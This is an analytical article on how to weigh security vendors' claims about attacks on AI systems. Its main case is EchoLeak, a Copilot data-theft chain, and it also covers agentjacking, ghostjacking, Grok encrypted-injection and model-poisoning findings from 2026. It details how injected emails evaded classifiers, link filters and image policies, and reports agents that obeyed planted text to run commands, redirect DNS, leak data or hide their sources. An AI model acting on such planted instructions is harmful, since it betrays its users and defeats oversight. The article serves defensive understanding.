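# Security vendor reports on new attacks against AI systems: how to judge their claims

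## What a security vendor's threat report is and what it claims

A threat report is a company's account of an attack, a flaw in somebody else's software, or the recent activity of a group of attackers, written by a company that sells security products (a security vendor). Vendors have published these reports free on their websites since about 2010. Many of the reports from 2025 and 2026 concern AI products: chat assistants, agents that carry out tasks for a user, and the software that connects both to email, files and the web. The vendor typically names the attack, presents it as the first of its kind and describes what a criminal could steal with it. The company that builds or runs the AI product (the maker) may publish its own account, which is usually much shorter. To decide how much of the vendor's report to believe, customers and journalists need to know a little about how the attacks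 work and why the vendor wrote it.

### How an email can give orders to an assistant

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, takes in text and predicts what comes next. A developer who builds an email assistant on such a model combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the messages the assistant has to read into a single input. Anyone who can email the user can therefore put text into the same input as the user's request.

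OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type as its user would. The attacker, who needs neither a password nor access to the user's computer, plants an email in the user's inbox with directions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, treats the directions as authoritative, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

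Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides the text in content the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a job applicant's CV.

The weakness is hard to remove. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent the older attack because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such division. It processes the user's request and the stranger's email in the same way, as text to continue, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this completely. He prefers to treat the model as a "confused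 deputy", a program that an outsider can cause to use privileges the outsider lacks. The potential harm then depends on which privileges the developer has given the model. An attacker can do much less harm through an assistant that can only summarise mail than through one that can also send it.

In a jailbreak, by contrast, the model's own user writes a prompt to get it to break its safety rules, for instance to obtain instructions for a weapon. Usage varies, so two reports can use the same word for different things. Sander Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by target. He calls it jailbreaking to attack a bare model, and prompt injection to trick an application that a developer has set up for some task, even if the user does the tricking.

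The resignation letter was a proof of concept, a demonstration by researchers that an attack can work. Exploitation "in the wild" means that real attackers have used the attack. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives the US cybersecurity agency's criteria for its official list of exploited flaws. A failed attempt by a real attacker counts as exploitation, and so does an attack on a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to be attacked, so a flaw can be "exploited in the wild" before anyone has lost anything. Scanning for a flaw, security research and proofs of concept don't count, even if the proof of concept is public.

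### Three kinds of document

A security vendor chooses the subject of its threat report, does the research, judges the result and publishes it, without needing anyone else's approval. Many vendors follow coordinated disclosure, which means they privately tell the maker of the affected system and wait to publish until there is a fix or a deadline has passed, but this is a custom rather than a requirement for publication.

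*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is a good example of a vendor's threat report. Itay Ravia led research at Aim Labs, which was part of the security vendor Aim Security and is now part of Cato Networks. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and documents to answer employees' questions. An outsider's email could make Copilot send private data to the attacker. Ravia explains each step of the attack and prints the exact link formats that got past Microsoft's filters, which is far more detail than most readers could find elsewhere. He does not say how many times his team tried the attack or how often it failed.

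An academic paper has to pass peer review. USENIX, the association that runs one of the main security conferences, asks for "original, scientifically sound work" in its 2027 call for papers. Authors must attach an appendix on what they will share with other researchers, and they have a week to answer the reviewers' criticisms. For the 2026 conference, USENIX rejected papers it had already accepted if the authors withheld their code or data without a satisfactory reason, and a separate committee checked that the promised material was online. Authors who answer their reviewers in April 2027 don't hand in the final text until June, and by then the maker may have replaced the model they attacked.

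Academic research on AI attacks often uses red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to learn where it fails. A red-teaming study normally counts the attacks that failed as well as those that succeeded. For example, Gray Swan ran a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Gray Swan is itself a security company, so vendors can use this method too.

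In an advisory, the maker tells customers that a flaw exists and what to do about it. The advisory usually goes with a CVE entry, a numbered record in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers needs "reasonable evidence" that the flaw exists. The organisation closest to the product, often the maker itself, gets the first opportunity to decide. The entry must name an affected product, give the flaw's type or cause, describe the flaw in prose and link to a public source. The description may not contain advertising. The rules do not require a finding that the flaw is new, a severity score, or evidence that anyone has exploited it.

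Microsoft wrote the EchoLeak entry itself, as the public copy in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* shows, and filed the flaw under a general category for injection weaknesses. The official description is one sentence long. A short notice makes sense for a service that runs on the maker's own servers, because customers have nothing to install. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, an advisory on a later Copilot flaw, tells customers that they don't need to take any action. But a reader who wants to know how an attack worked will learn very little from such a notice and has to go back to the security vendor.

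### What the vendor gains

A buyer of security products cannot easily tell which firm would stop an attack, so firms show their skill by publishing analyses of difficult cases. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, examined 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. They regard the commercial reports primarily as marketing, which typically informs readers about a threat and then points them to products against it. They quote a researcher at the vendor Kaspersky who called the aim a "PR-coup". Another industry researcher told them that a finding needs "something unique" to get into a public report.

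The counts by Maschmeyer and colleagues mainly show whom the firms write about. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13 per cent) discussed attacks on civil society groups, which can seldom afford expensive protection, and only 22 made such attacks their main subject. The evidence that firms favour novelty is thinner, consisting of public statements, earlier research and one formal interview. All of the data predate today's AI assistants, but the incentive has probably not weakened since. Maschmeyer and colleagues also acknowledge that the reports have a wider benefit, since defenders who buy nothing can still read them and act on them. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), a study of whether research on attackers is worth its price, gives a similar caution. Vendors dominate the literature on that question too, and their conflict of interest calls for scrutiny but does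 not make the data wrong.

Schulhoff is much harsher about AI security firms. He runs HackAPrompt, a public competition in attacking language models that has collected over 600,000 attacks. He describes how a sale might go, in an account he calls "somewhat speculative". The head of security at a large company has heard that prompt injection is a serious problem and calls in an AI security firm. The firm runs an automated red-teaming tool, usually a language model that writes and refines attacks, against the company's models and shows that they will produce hate speech or give customers bad advice. It then offers a guardrail, usually another language model trained to tell harmful inputs and outputs from harmless ones, and the alarmed customer signs a large contract.

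Schulhoff objects that the demonstration could not have failed. Every current model is vulnerable to some prompts, so an automated attacker will always find thousands of them, and the customer learns nothing particular about its own system. He also objects that vendors usually test the guardrail on a fixed list of prompts that people wrote to beat other models. With researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, he tested guardrails and other defences against human and automated attackers that could adapt to each defence, and found all of the defences easy to break.

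I̶t̶ should be said that Schulhoff has things to sell as well.

His essay ends by offering courses, a certification exam, private red-teaming engagements and advice for companies, so it has the same two-part structure as the reports he criticises. In February 2026 he also added a note admitting that he had misdescribed CaMeL, one of the better-known defences against prompt injection. Neither point refutes his argument. David C, who writes for a government body that doesn't sell guardrails, gives compatible advice, which is to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection and to look for sellers who understand how their product reduces the risk.

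The EchoLeak report partly fits the pattern. In the report's closing questions and answers, Ravia tells readers who want protection that Aim Labs has developed a real-time guardrail against this type of attack, but he gives no test results for it. However, Microsoft confirmed the flaw, fixed it on its own servers and thanked Aim Labs, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The demonstration could also have failed, since getting data out of Copilot is harder than coaxing hate speech out of a chatbot. It meant defeating a classifier for malicious prompts, a filter on outgoing links and a browser rule about where images may come from. Makers pay for findings of this sort. OpenAI, for example, rewards outside researchers who show a realistic path by which an attack could expose users' data, according to its *Understanding prompt injections* (2025).

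The bias towards striking attacks would remain even without the sales motive. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 academic overviews of the field and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Among those published in security conferences and journals, 189 were on attacks and 90 on defences. Zhang argues that academics can often publish one new way to make a system fail, even if they show it only under favourable conditions, whereas a defence has to hold up against everything. Companies that make AI systems also have a reputation to protect, and OpenAI told the story of the resignation letter in a post about how it had already strengthened the agent.

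### New, severe, happening

On the first page of his report, Ravia calls EchoLeak "critical" and the first known "zero-click" AI vulnerability, meaning one that requires no special action by the victim. He also says that Aim Labs knows of no affected customers. These are separate claims, because how new an attack is doesn't determine how much harm it does.

Establishing that an attack is new requires a search of earlier work and a comparison of root causes. A working demonstration isn't enough, because an attack works equally well the second time somebody discovers it. The answer also depends on whether the claim is about one flaw in one product, a technique, or a whole class of attacks. Ravia classifies EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection, a category that already existed. He then proposes a narrower category, "LLM Scope Violation", for cases where untrusted text makes a model access trusted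 data. He defends it by analogy with one kind of memory error, which engineers had to name separately before they could build a specific defence against it. The analogy is a reason to find the label useful, but it doesn't establish whether anybody had carried out such an attack before.

Severity depends on what the attacker gains and on the preconditions, which are the things that must already be true for the attack to work. A test against the real product with its ordinary settings is good evidence of severity, and a test against a specially prepared copy is much weaker. Many reports also give a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 under a common scoring system, though two parties can score the same flaw differently. The report's wording matters as much as the score. Ravia writes that EchoLeak led to "the complete compromise of M365 Copilot data integrity". In security, integrity means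 that nobody has tampered with the data, but the attack he describes copies data without altering it. It breached confidentiality, which is serious, but only for material Copilot could reach in that conversation.

Showing that an attack is happening requires evidence from server logs, malicious messages collected from real inboxes, or victims. Even a good proof of concept cannot replace that evidence. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the EchoLeak flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company was better placed than anyone to know, and outsiders had little means of checking.

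Attackers' use of a technique can also change while the technique stays the same. In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to a significant extent. By July 2026 the security vendor Proofpoint was reporting that criminals were developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, some from about $150 a month, according to eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. The advertisements are evidence that sellers expect to find buyers, but they don't show whether the tools work or whether anyone has lost data to them.

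## EchoLeak: does a chain of known weaknesses make a new class of attack?

Aim Labs had a working version of the EchoLeak attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft that month, according to the timeline in Reddy and Gujral's (2025) academic case study, *EchoLeak*. Microsoft finished its fix in May and published its advisory on 11 June, and Aim Labs released its full report the same day. There are no known victims, and CISA recorded no exploitation when it reviewed the CVE entry three days later, according to GCVE's copy of the entry.

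The flaw was real and Microsoft fixed it. It is harder to say whether Aim Labs had found a new kind of attack. Ravia presents EchoLeak as a new technique with a new name, but other researchers had already demonstrated most of its steps.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the mail, files and chats that the employee can open and adds passages that seem relevant to the model's input, along with the question. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search can also pick out an email from a stranger, since that email is in the same mailbox as the employee's other mail.

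The attacker's email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to catch messages giving instructions to an AI. Aim Labs addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI. The classifier let the email through as ordinary office mail, but the model still followed the instructions.

Next, the search had to find the email. Searches of this kind often turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar numbers for passages on similar subjects. A short email on one subject would come up only for questions close to that subject. Ravia's team first considered sending many copies of the text with random changes, such as a 5 in place of an s. The model would still understand the copies, but their embeddings would differ. In a test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, the embeddings of a text and its altered copy could be less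 alike than those of "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But the team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it chose a cruder method. It wrote one long email in sections, with headings that promised a complete guide to employee onboarding, HR questions, leave of absence and so on, and repeated the same instructions under every heading. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". He reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

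Suppose an employee now asks Copilot about parental leave. The model's input contains the question, some internal documents and the attacker's text, which instructs the model to add the most sensitive information in that input to the end of a web address. The address leads to the attacker's server, which can log the full address of every request, so opening it gives the attacker the information.

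Microsoft had expected something like this, and Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. But the filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the formatting language Copilot uses. Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line, like a footnote, and the filter missed links written that way. This gave Aim Labs an attack that needed one click. The footnote style also worked for images, which a browser loads automatically, so the attack no longer needed the click.

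The last obstacle was Copilot's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but many Microsoft sites were. Aim Labs found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address on the browser's behalf, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. It then found a Microsoft Teams service that did the same without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which forwarded the request to the attacker with the stolen data inside it. The email also contained an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer.

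The attack worked only if the victim used Copilot, but normal use was enough. Reddy and Gujral include this precondition in their threat model, which assumes an employee who at least occasionally asks Copilot for something. The attacker could get anything in the model's input at that moment, including the earlier conversation and any documents the search had retrieved.

Aim's two accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a shorter page for customers, says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced such options, so perhaps Ravia describes Copilot before the patches and the shorter page describes it afterwards.

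### Two years of similar thefts

The idea goes back to early 2023, when Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They predicted that assistants that follow instructions in emails, access personal data and send emails could be attacked with no human in the loop. They had no such assistant to attack, so they built a mock one and gave it prepared emails. A malicious email made the assistant forward that email to everyone in the address book. Their attack on Bing Chat, a real Microsoft product, achieved less. The hijacked chatbot coaxed a user into revealing his name, then offered him a link that would send the name to the attacker.

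In April 2023 Roman Samoilenko showed that an image could replace the link. Simon Willison, a software developer who keeps a list of such attacks on his blog, described the trick in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023). ChatGPT displayed images from any site, so a prompt could make it put chat data into an image address. The victim had to paste the malicious prompt into ChatGPT, so Samoilenko added it to text that people copied from a website. OpenAI began to address the problem in December.

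Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, removed the need for pasting. *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how a comment or an advertisement on a web page could take over Bing Chat when a user opened the page and started chatting. The model then summarised the page and the conversation, added any passwords it found on the page, and put the result into an image address. Rehberger reported this to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. Microsoft told him in June that it had a fix, part of which seems to have been a content security policy that allowed images only from a few trusted sites.

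The closest precedent for EchoLeak is Rehberger's September 2023 attack on Google's chatbot Bard, which already had a policy of that kind. As he explains in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, the policy allowed images from Google's own domains, and Google lets anyone run small scripts on one of them. He wrote a script there that saved any data sent to it in an image address. He then planted instructions in a shared document, claiming that the legal department required every reader to follow them. When a user brought the document into a chat, Bard sent the opening words of the conversation to Rehberger's script. He says the attack took him ten tries. It therefore combined instructions addressed to human readers, an image that carried the data, and one of the maker's own domains to pass the data on.

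He took much less from Bard than Aim Labs could take from Copilot, but in early 2024 he also stole email from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes a malicious email that made Copilot search for other messages, such as one containing login codes, and write their contents into a link in invisible characters. The victim had to click the link. Microsoft had closed his first report, which covered only the invisible characters, as low severity, but opened a case after he demonstrated the whole theft. Michael Bargury presented another email attack on Copilot at the DEF CON hacking conference that August. Willison notes in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* that this attack also needed a click.

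The search step has a precedent too. In August 2024 the security vendor PromptArmor published *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*. An attacker with an account in a company's Slack workspace posted instructions in a public channel that nobody else had joined. When a colleague asked Slack's assistant for an API key, a kind of password for software, the assistant found both the key and the attacker's message. It then showed the colleague a link containing the key and didn't list the attacker's message among its sources. Slack considered the evidence insufficient and said searching public channels was intended behaviour.

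| Attack | Where the instructions were | What the attacker could take | How the data left | What the victim had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Comment or advertisement on a web page | The page and the conversation | Image address | Open the page and chat |
| Google Bard, 2023 | Shared document | The conversation | Image address on a Google domain | Bring the document into a chat |
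| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | Email or shared document | Other emails and documents | Link with invisible text | Have Copilot read the message, then click |
| Slack AI, 2024 | Public Slack channel | Messages in private channels | Link | Ask a related question, then click |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Anything in the model's input | Image address, through Teams | Ask a related question |

The image trick was already familiar by June 2024, when Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* called a new case "yet another example of the same vulnerability". It listed five earlier cases, in ChatGPT, Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM.

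### First at what?

Ravia's summary calls EchoLeak the "first known zero-click AI vulnerability". If "zero-click" means that the data leaves without a click, EchoLeak was not the first, because the browser automatically loaded Rehberger's images in both Bing Chat and Bard about two years earlier. Rehberger used the term "zero click" for the image step in his post on Bard.

Ravia makes a narrower claim in the questions and answers at the end of his report. He says EchoLeak is the first zero-click flaw in a widely used generative AI product that exploits an AI weakness, doesn't depend on specific user behaviour and doesn't restrict what the attacker can take. He acknowledges that earlier attacks could steal data if the user pointed the chatbot at a malicious source or the attacker accepted tight limits on what to steal. The earlier cases don't contradict this narrower claim. The victims of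 the Bing Chat and Bard attacks had to open a particular page or document, and the Slack AI victim and the earlier Copilot victims had to click a link. The difference matters in practice because a company can train its staff to distrust links but can hardly tell them to stop asking Copilot questions.

Ravia also calls EchoLeak "the first practical attack" that criminals could use as a weapon against a language-model application. That claim is much harder to defend. Rehberger's attacks worked on live products, he described the one on Copilot as reliable, and the makers fixed the flaws. Criminals also find ordinary phishing practical enough, even though it depends on clicks. Ravia's best support for the claim is that his team, unlike previous researchers, showed how an attacker would exploit the flaw at scale. RAG spraying does go beyond the Slack attack, in which one message targeted one particular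 question, but nobody can tell how far without a retrieval rate.

Aim Labs may also have doubted the wording. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a news article about the report, quotes the same passage as "a novel practical attack". That version also describes the theft of sensitive data, where the copy on Cato's website has the mistaken phrase about data integrity. One version must be a revision, but it isn't clear which came first.

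Others have still repeated the claim that EchoLeak was the first attack of its kind. Infosecurity Magazine's article opens with "In a world first". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising a prompt injection to get data out of a production AI system. They write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical, with no confirmed real-world breaches. But EchoLeak had no confirmed breach either, and the Bing Chat theft had already worked on a production system in 2023. Their account of the attack rests mainly on Aim Labs' own publications, so despite its academic form, it is not independent support for the claim.

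### What a new name could be good for

Ravia concedes that the best existing classification for EchoLeak is indirect prompt injection, which is part of the top entry on a widely used list of AI risks from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. He argues that adding the term "LLM Scope Violation" would help with defence, and he bases this argument on a comparison with buffer overflows.

A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits, and the excess overwrites whatever is next to it. In what Ravia calls a stack overflow, the memory is part of the program's stack, which also stores the address of the code to run next. An attacker who overwrites that address can take control of the program. The standard defence puts a secret value, called a stack canary, between the data and the address. The program checks the canary before using the address and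 stops if the value has changed. This defence wouldn't make sense for overflows elsewhere in memory. Ravia argues that engineers needed a name for the narrower problem to develop the defence, and that AI security needs more specific terms for the same reason.

Willison (2025) disagreed in a blog post the day the report came out. He calls EchoLeak an "extended variant" of data thefts already seen in a dozen products, and sees no new pattern and little need for a new term. He thinks the underlying fault has always been that a model cannot take account of where a piece of text came from once everything is in one input. Willison has some stake in the older vocabulary, since he coined "prompt injection" in 2022.

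His objection rebuts the claim that the pattern is new, but it doesn't fully rebut the argument from stack overflows. All buffer overflows share a root cause too, but the narrower name was still useful if it helped somebody build the canary. So the term is worth using if it leads to a defence that "indirect prompt injection" does not.

The term "scope violation" highlights that the instructions come from an untrusted source while the data comes from a trusted one. A system that tracked both sources could stop a stranger's email from directing the use of internal documents.

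Microsoft's researchers had already built such a system, a program called FIDES that supervises an AI agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) described it in May 2025, before Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak. FIDES labels all data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and keeps these labels attached at each step. Before the agent does anything with consequences, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. For example, a policy can bar the agent from sending messages to outside addresses once an untrusted email has entered the model's input, whatever the email contains. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks and attacks. Practical attacks succeeded when the researchers switched the policy checks off.

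This defence is more like a stack canary than a classifier is, because it works however the attacker words the message. But Costa and colleagues didn't need a new name for the attack. They called it indirect prompt injection and took the defence from information-flow control, an established field of computer security. They did not test the defence on Copilot. To stop EchoLeak, its policy would have to treat displaying an image as sending data out.

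Ravia had a different defence in mind, a guardrail that examines text while the assistant is running. He identifies the "core red flag" in the EchoLeak email as the sentence that asks for sensitive information from outside the email. A guardrail that looked for such sentences might have caught a message that Microsoft's classifier missed, and this is probably the best argument for the term. But unlike a canary, the guardrail would still have to judge the attacker's wording, which the attacker can change.

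Microsoft drew a different lesson from the same comparison. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) mentions stack canaries as an example of accepting that some attacks will get in and preventing them from doing damage. Microsoft says it blocked data theft through images after a report from Rehberger, and that in such cases it also looks for variants of the flaw. It already had the right kind of defence against EchoLeak's data theft, but had left gaps in it, which let EchoLeak get data out through two variants, the footnote style for links and images and a Teams address on the list of allowed sites.

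There is a respectable case for finer terms in general. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) review 36 studies and incidents and argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all. They think the label encourages people to expect that a sufficiently accurate classifier will solve the problem. They divide attacks into seven stages, such as getting text into the model's input, remaining in its memory and spreading to other systems, and discuss which defences apply to each. Ravia wants a finer vocabulary to help with this kind of analysis, but the analysis takes much more than a new name. Brodt and colleagues also have their own term to promote, "promptware".

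Microsoft, by contrast, classified the flaw under existing categories that aren't specific to AI. A CVE entry normally gives the type of flaw by its number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. In the summer of 2025, the entry for CVE-2025-32711 listed CWE-77, command injection, in which outside input alters a command that a program passes on. The current version, which Microsoft last edited in February 2026, lists CWE-74, a broader category for injection of all kinds. The classification is only weak evidence against a new class of attack, because an organisation that fills in a CVE entry picks from the available categories and doesn't have to consider whether the flaw is new.

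Aim's term has had some use since. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit an agent's memory, uses both Aim's term and "indirect prompt injection" to describe EchoLeak. Defences mostly still go by their older names. Microsoft (2026) introduced a filter for malicious emails in July 2026 as "prompt injection protection", and in November *Flowsh* (2026) applied information-flow control to the command line that some agents use to operate a computer.

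The method Aim Labs used to extract data has also reappeared in what Willison (2026) called a "classic prompt injection attack". The flaw, which he described in January, was in the email assistant Superhuman AI. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a malicious message could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's Google Form. The assistant sent the data in an image address, which the content security policy allowed because it permitted images from docs.google.com.

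## Named attacks of summer 2026: how new techniques are counted

Security vendors introduced about twenty new names for attacks in the summer of 2026, compared with the single name EchoLeak. Tenet Security, a start-up, announced "agentjacking" in June and "ghostjacking" in August. In July CrowdStrike, one of the largest security vendors, added 18 techniques to its catalogue of prompt injections, and in August Adversa AI announced "cryptographic context injection". One news site instead traced four separate findings from July to a single flaw. Readers could conclude that attackers had gained twenty new techniques or that researchers kept finding the same weakness, depending on which source they believed.

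### Strangers' text by new routes

Agentjacking starts with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from other companies' websites and apps. A website that uses Sentry has a key in its public code so that visitors' browsers can send reports, and an attacker can copy the key to send a fake one. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a fake report containing a command, laid out to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer later asks a coding agent to deal with the open errors, the agent fetches the report through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI models to outside tools and data. The agent treats the command as advice and runs it on the developer's machine, where the command can access cloud keys and passwords.

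Tenet's attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time against popular coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, according to *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026). Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't prevent the attack. Tenet also counts 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning those whose keys would accept a fake report. They may not all have an agent that reads the reports and can run commands.

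Tenet calls agentjacking "a new class of attack", but later in the same post it writes that "The innovation is not a novel exploit", which is closer to the truth. By Tenet's account, the flaw is that agents cannot tell the data they read from an instruction to act, which is also what makes indirect prompt injection possible. Tenet's contribution was to find a route that many companies had left open to anyone with a public key. It told Sentry six days before publishing. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" and added a filter for one particular string. The timing of the post also suited Tenet, whose launch Riley (2026) covered eight days later in *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*.

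In August Tenet extended the attack to other tools and called the result ghostjacking. *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall* (Coker, 2026) describes the version for Cloudflare, whose firewall copies the requests it blocks into a log. The attacker puts instructions in a request that the firewall is sure to block. When an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent follows the instructions and changes the company's DNS records so that its web traffic and email go to the attacker. This worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code.

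Coker's article opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. Its figures are for how many of those companies use Cloudflare (42 per cent) and the monitoring service Datadog (48 per cent), and a company can use either without letting an agent act on what it reads there. Tenet itself writes that the flaws in Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog "are the same shape". It recommends blocking an agent's outgoing connections by default and having a person approve every command, which would also hinder most other indirect prompt injections.

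Adversa's attack on xAI's chatbot Grok begins when a user asks Grok to summarise an ordinary web page that contains an encrypted block, the key, and directions for decrypting it. A filter that scans the page for malicious instructions can't read the block, because it doesn't run the decryption. Grok decrypts the block in the sandbox where it runs small programs, and the program outputs the attacker's instructions. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) argues that the model trusts this output more than it would the same words on a web page. Grok then collects the user's name, rough location and prompts from the conversation, and opens a web address that contains them. Adversa reported the attack to xAI on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August.

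Adversa is more careful about novelty than Tenet. It cites two earlier attacks, CipherChat and CodeChameleon, that disguised requests with codes, and it credits Johann Rehberger with stealing data through chatbots' code tools since 2023. It claims that the new part is how the instructions arrive. A model could decode the older codes by itself, but it has to run a program to decrypt strong encryption. Adversa admits that a weaker code might have got past the same filters, and it gives no success rates. Grok also has to follow the page's readable instructions before it decrypts anything, so the attack begins as an ordinary indirect prompt injection, and Adversa calls it an indirect prompt injection in the heading of its Grok section.

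Adversa uses the same name for an attack on Google's Gemini in which the user supplies the encrypted text to get forbidden answers. That is a jailbreak, so the name covers attacks by users as well as attacks on them. For agents, Adversa recommends tracking where text came from, even after decryption, and blocking risky actions that depend on untrusted text. Microsoft's FIDES already works on this principle.

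### One flaw or four?

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covers four findings from July and concludes that they share a flaw. It argues that in each case the model behaves as it should and the failure lies in the system around it.

Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude read pages and click on the user's behalf. The extension has nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Clicking a certain button on claude.ai starts a task, but the extension never checks that a person made the click (The Hacker News, 2026). Any other extension that can run a script on claude.ai can therefore fake the click. By default the user still has to approve the task, but a user who has turned on "Act without asking" sees no approval request.

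Manifold's proposed fix is one line of code that rejects clicks made by scripts. After an earlier report from the vendor LayerX, Anthropic had limited other extensions to the nine tasks. This limited the requests without restricting who could make them, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026). Anthropic closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem through LayerX's report. The Hacker News unpacked the version of the extension released on 7 July and found the faulty code still in it, which is better evidence than most vendors' claims get.

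Manifold classifies the flaw as indirect prompt injection. That seems wrong, because the attacker doesn't write any text for the model and only picks one of nine prompts that Anthropic wrote. LayerX called the earlier flaw a confused deputy, and that term fits this one too.

The other three findings don't match the article's description. In one, researchers emailed an inbox connected to an AI agent. In more than half of cases, the agent misbehaved by obeying the email and saving the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory, where they could influence every later conversation. The Next Web mentions remedies such as asking before the agent writes to memory and recording where data came from.

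Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the code-security vendor Semgrep used ten training examples to poison an open-weight model, which anyone can download. This took about an hour and cost less than £75. The model then wrote code with a hidden security hole, even in response to prompts that weren't in its training data. A prompt filter can't stop this attack because the prompts are harmless. Users would need to know who had trained the model, or to check the code it wrote.

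PromptArmor's finding is about product changes, not an attack. The company tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack, and found that 931 of them changed within six weeks. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which can. A customer who approved the old version may not know this, so it makes sense to review a connector again when it changes.

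The common factor in the four findings is that somebody trusted something too much. This is true of most security failures, so it doesn't help anyone choose between checking clicks and checking who trained a model.

### What CrowdStrike counts

CrowdStrike uses much finer categories. Its catalogue began at Pangea, a company it later bought, where the researcher James Hoagland explained the attacks on a free poster. Pangea's *The Prompt Injection Taxonomy* advertised "over 150 methods". After the purchase, CrowdStrike repeated that figure and said it had analysed more than 300,000 malicious prompts. Its *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* had reached "185+" techniques by March 2026. CrowdStrike put the total at over 200 in its July announcement and was advertising "220+" by November.

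CrowdStrike's *What is prompt injection?* explains that the catalogue has two kinds of entry. An "injection method" is the channel by which malicious text reaches the model, such as a hidden part of a web page. A "prompting technique" is the way the attacker words or packages the text, such as an urgent request from the compliance department. A real attack usually combines the two, so one incident can match several entries.

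CrowdStrike (2026) described five of the 18 additions in July:

- a rule that does nothing until a certain word or event triggers it
- a ban on the words or steps that a model would use to refuse a request
- a command cut into harmless-looking pieces, with directions for putting them together
- an imitation of the special markers that separate a system's instructions from other text
- malicious text that a user unknowingly copies into a document or customer record, where an assistant later reads it

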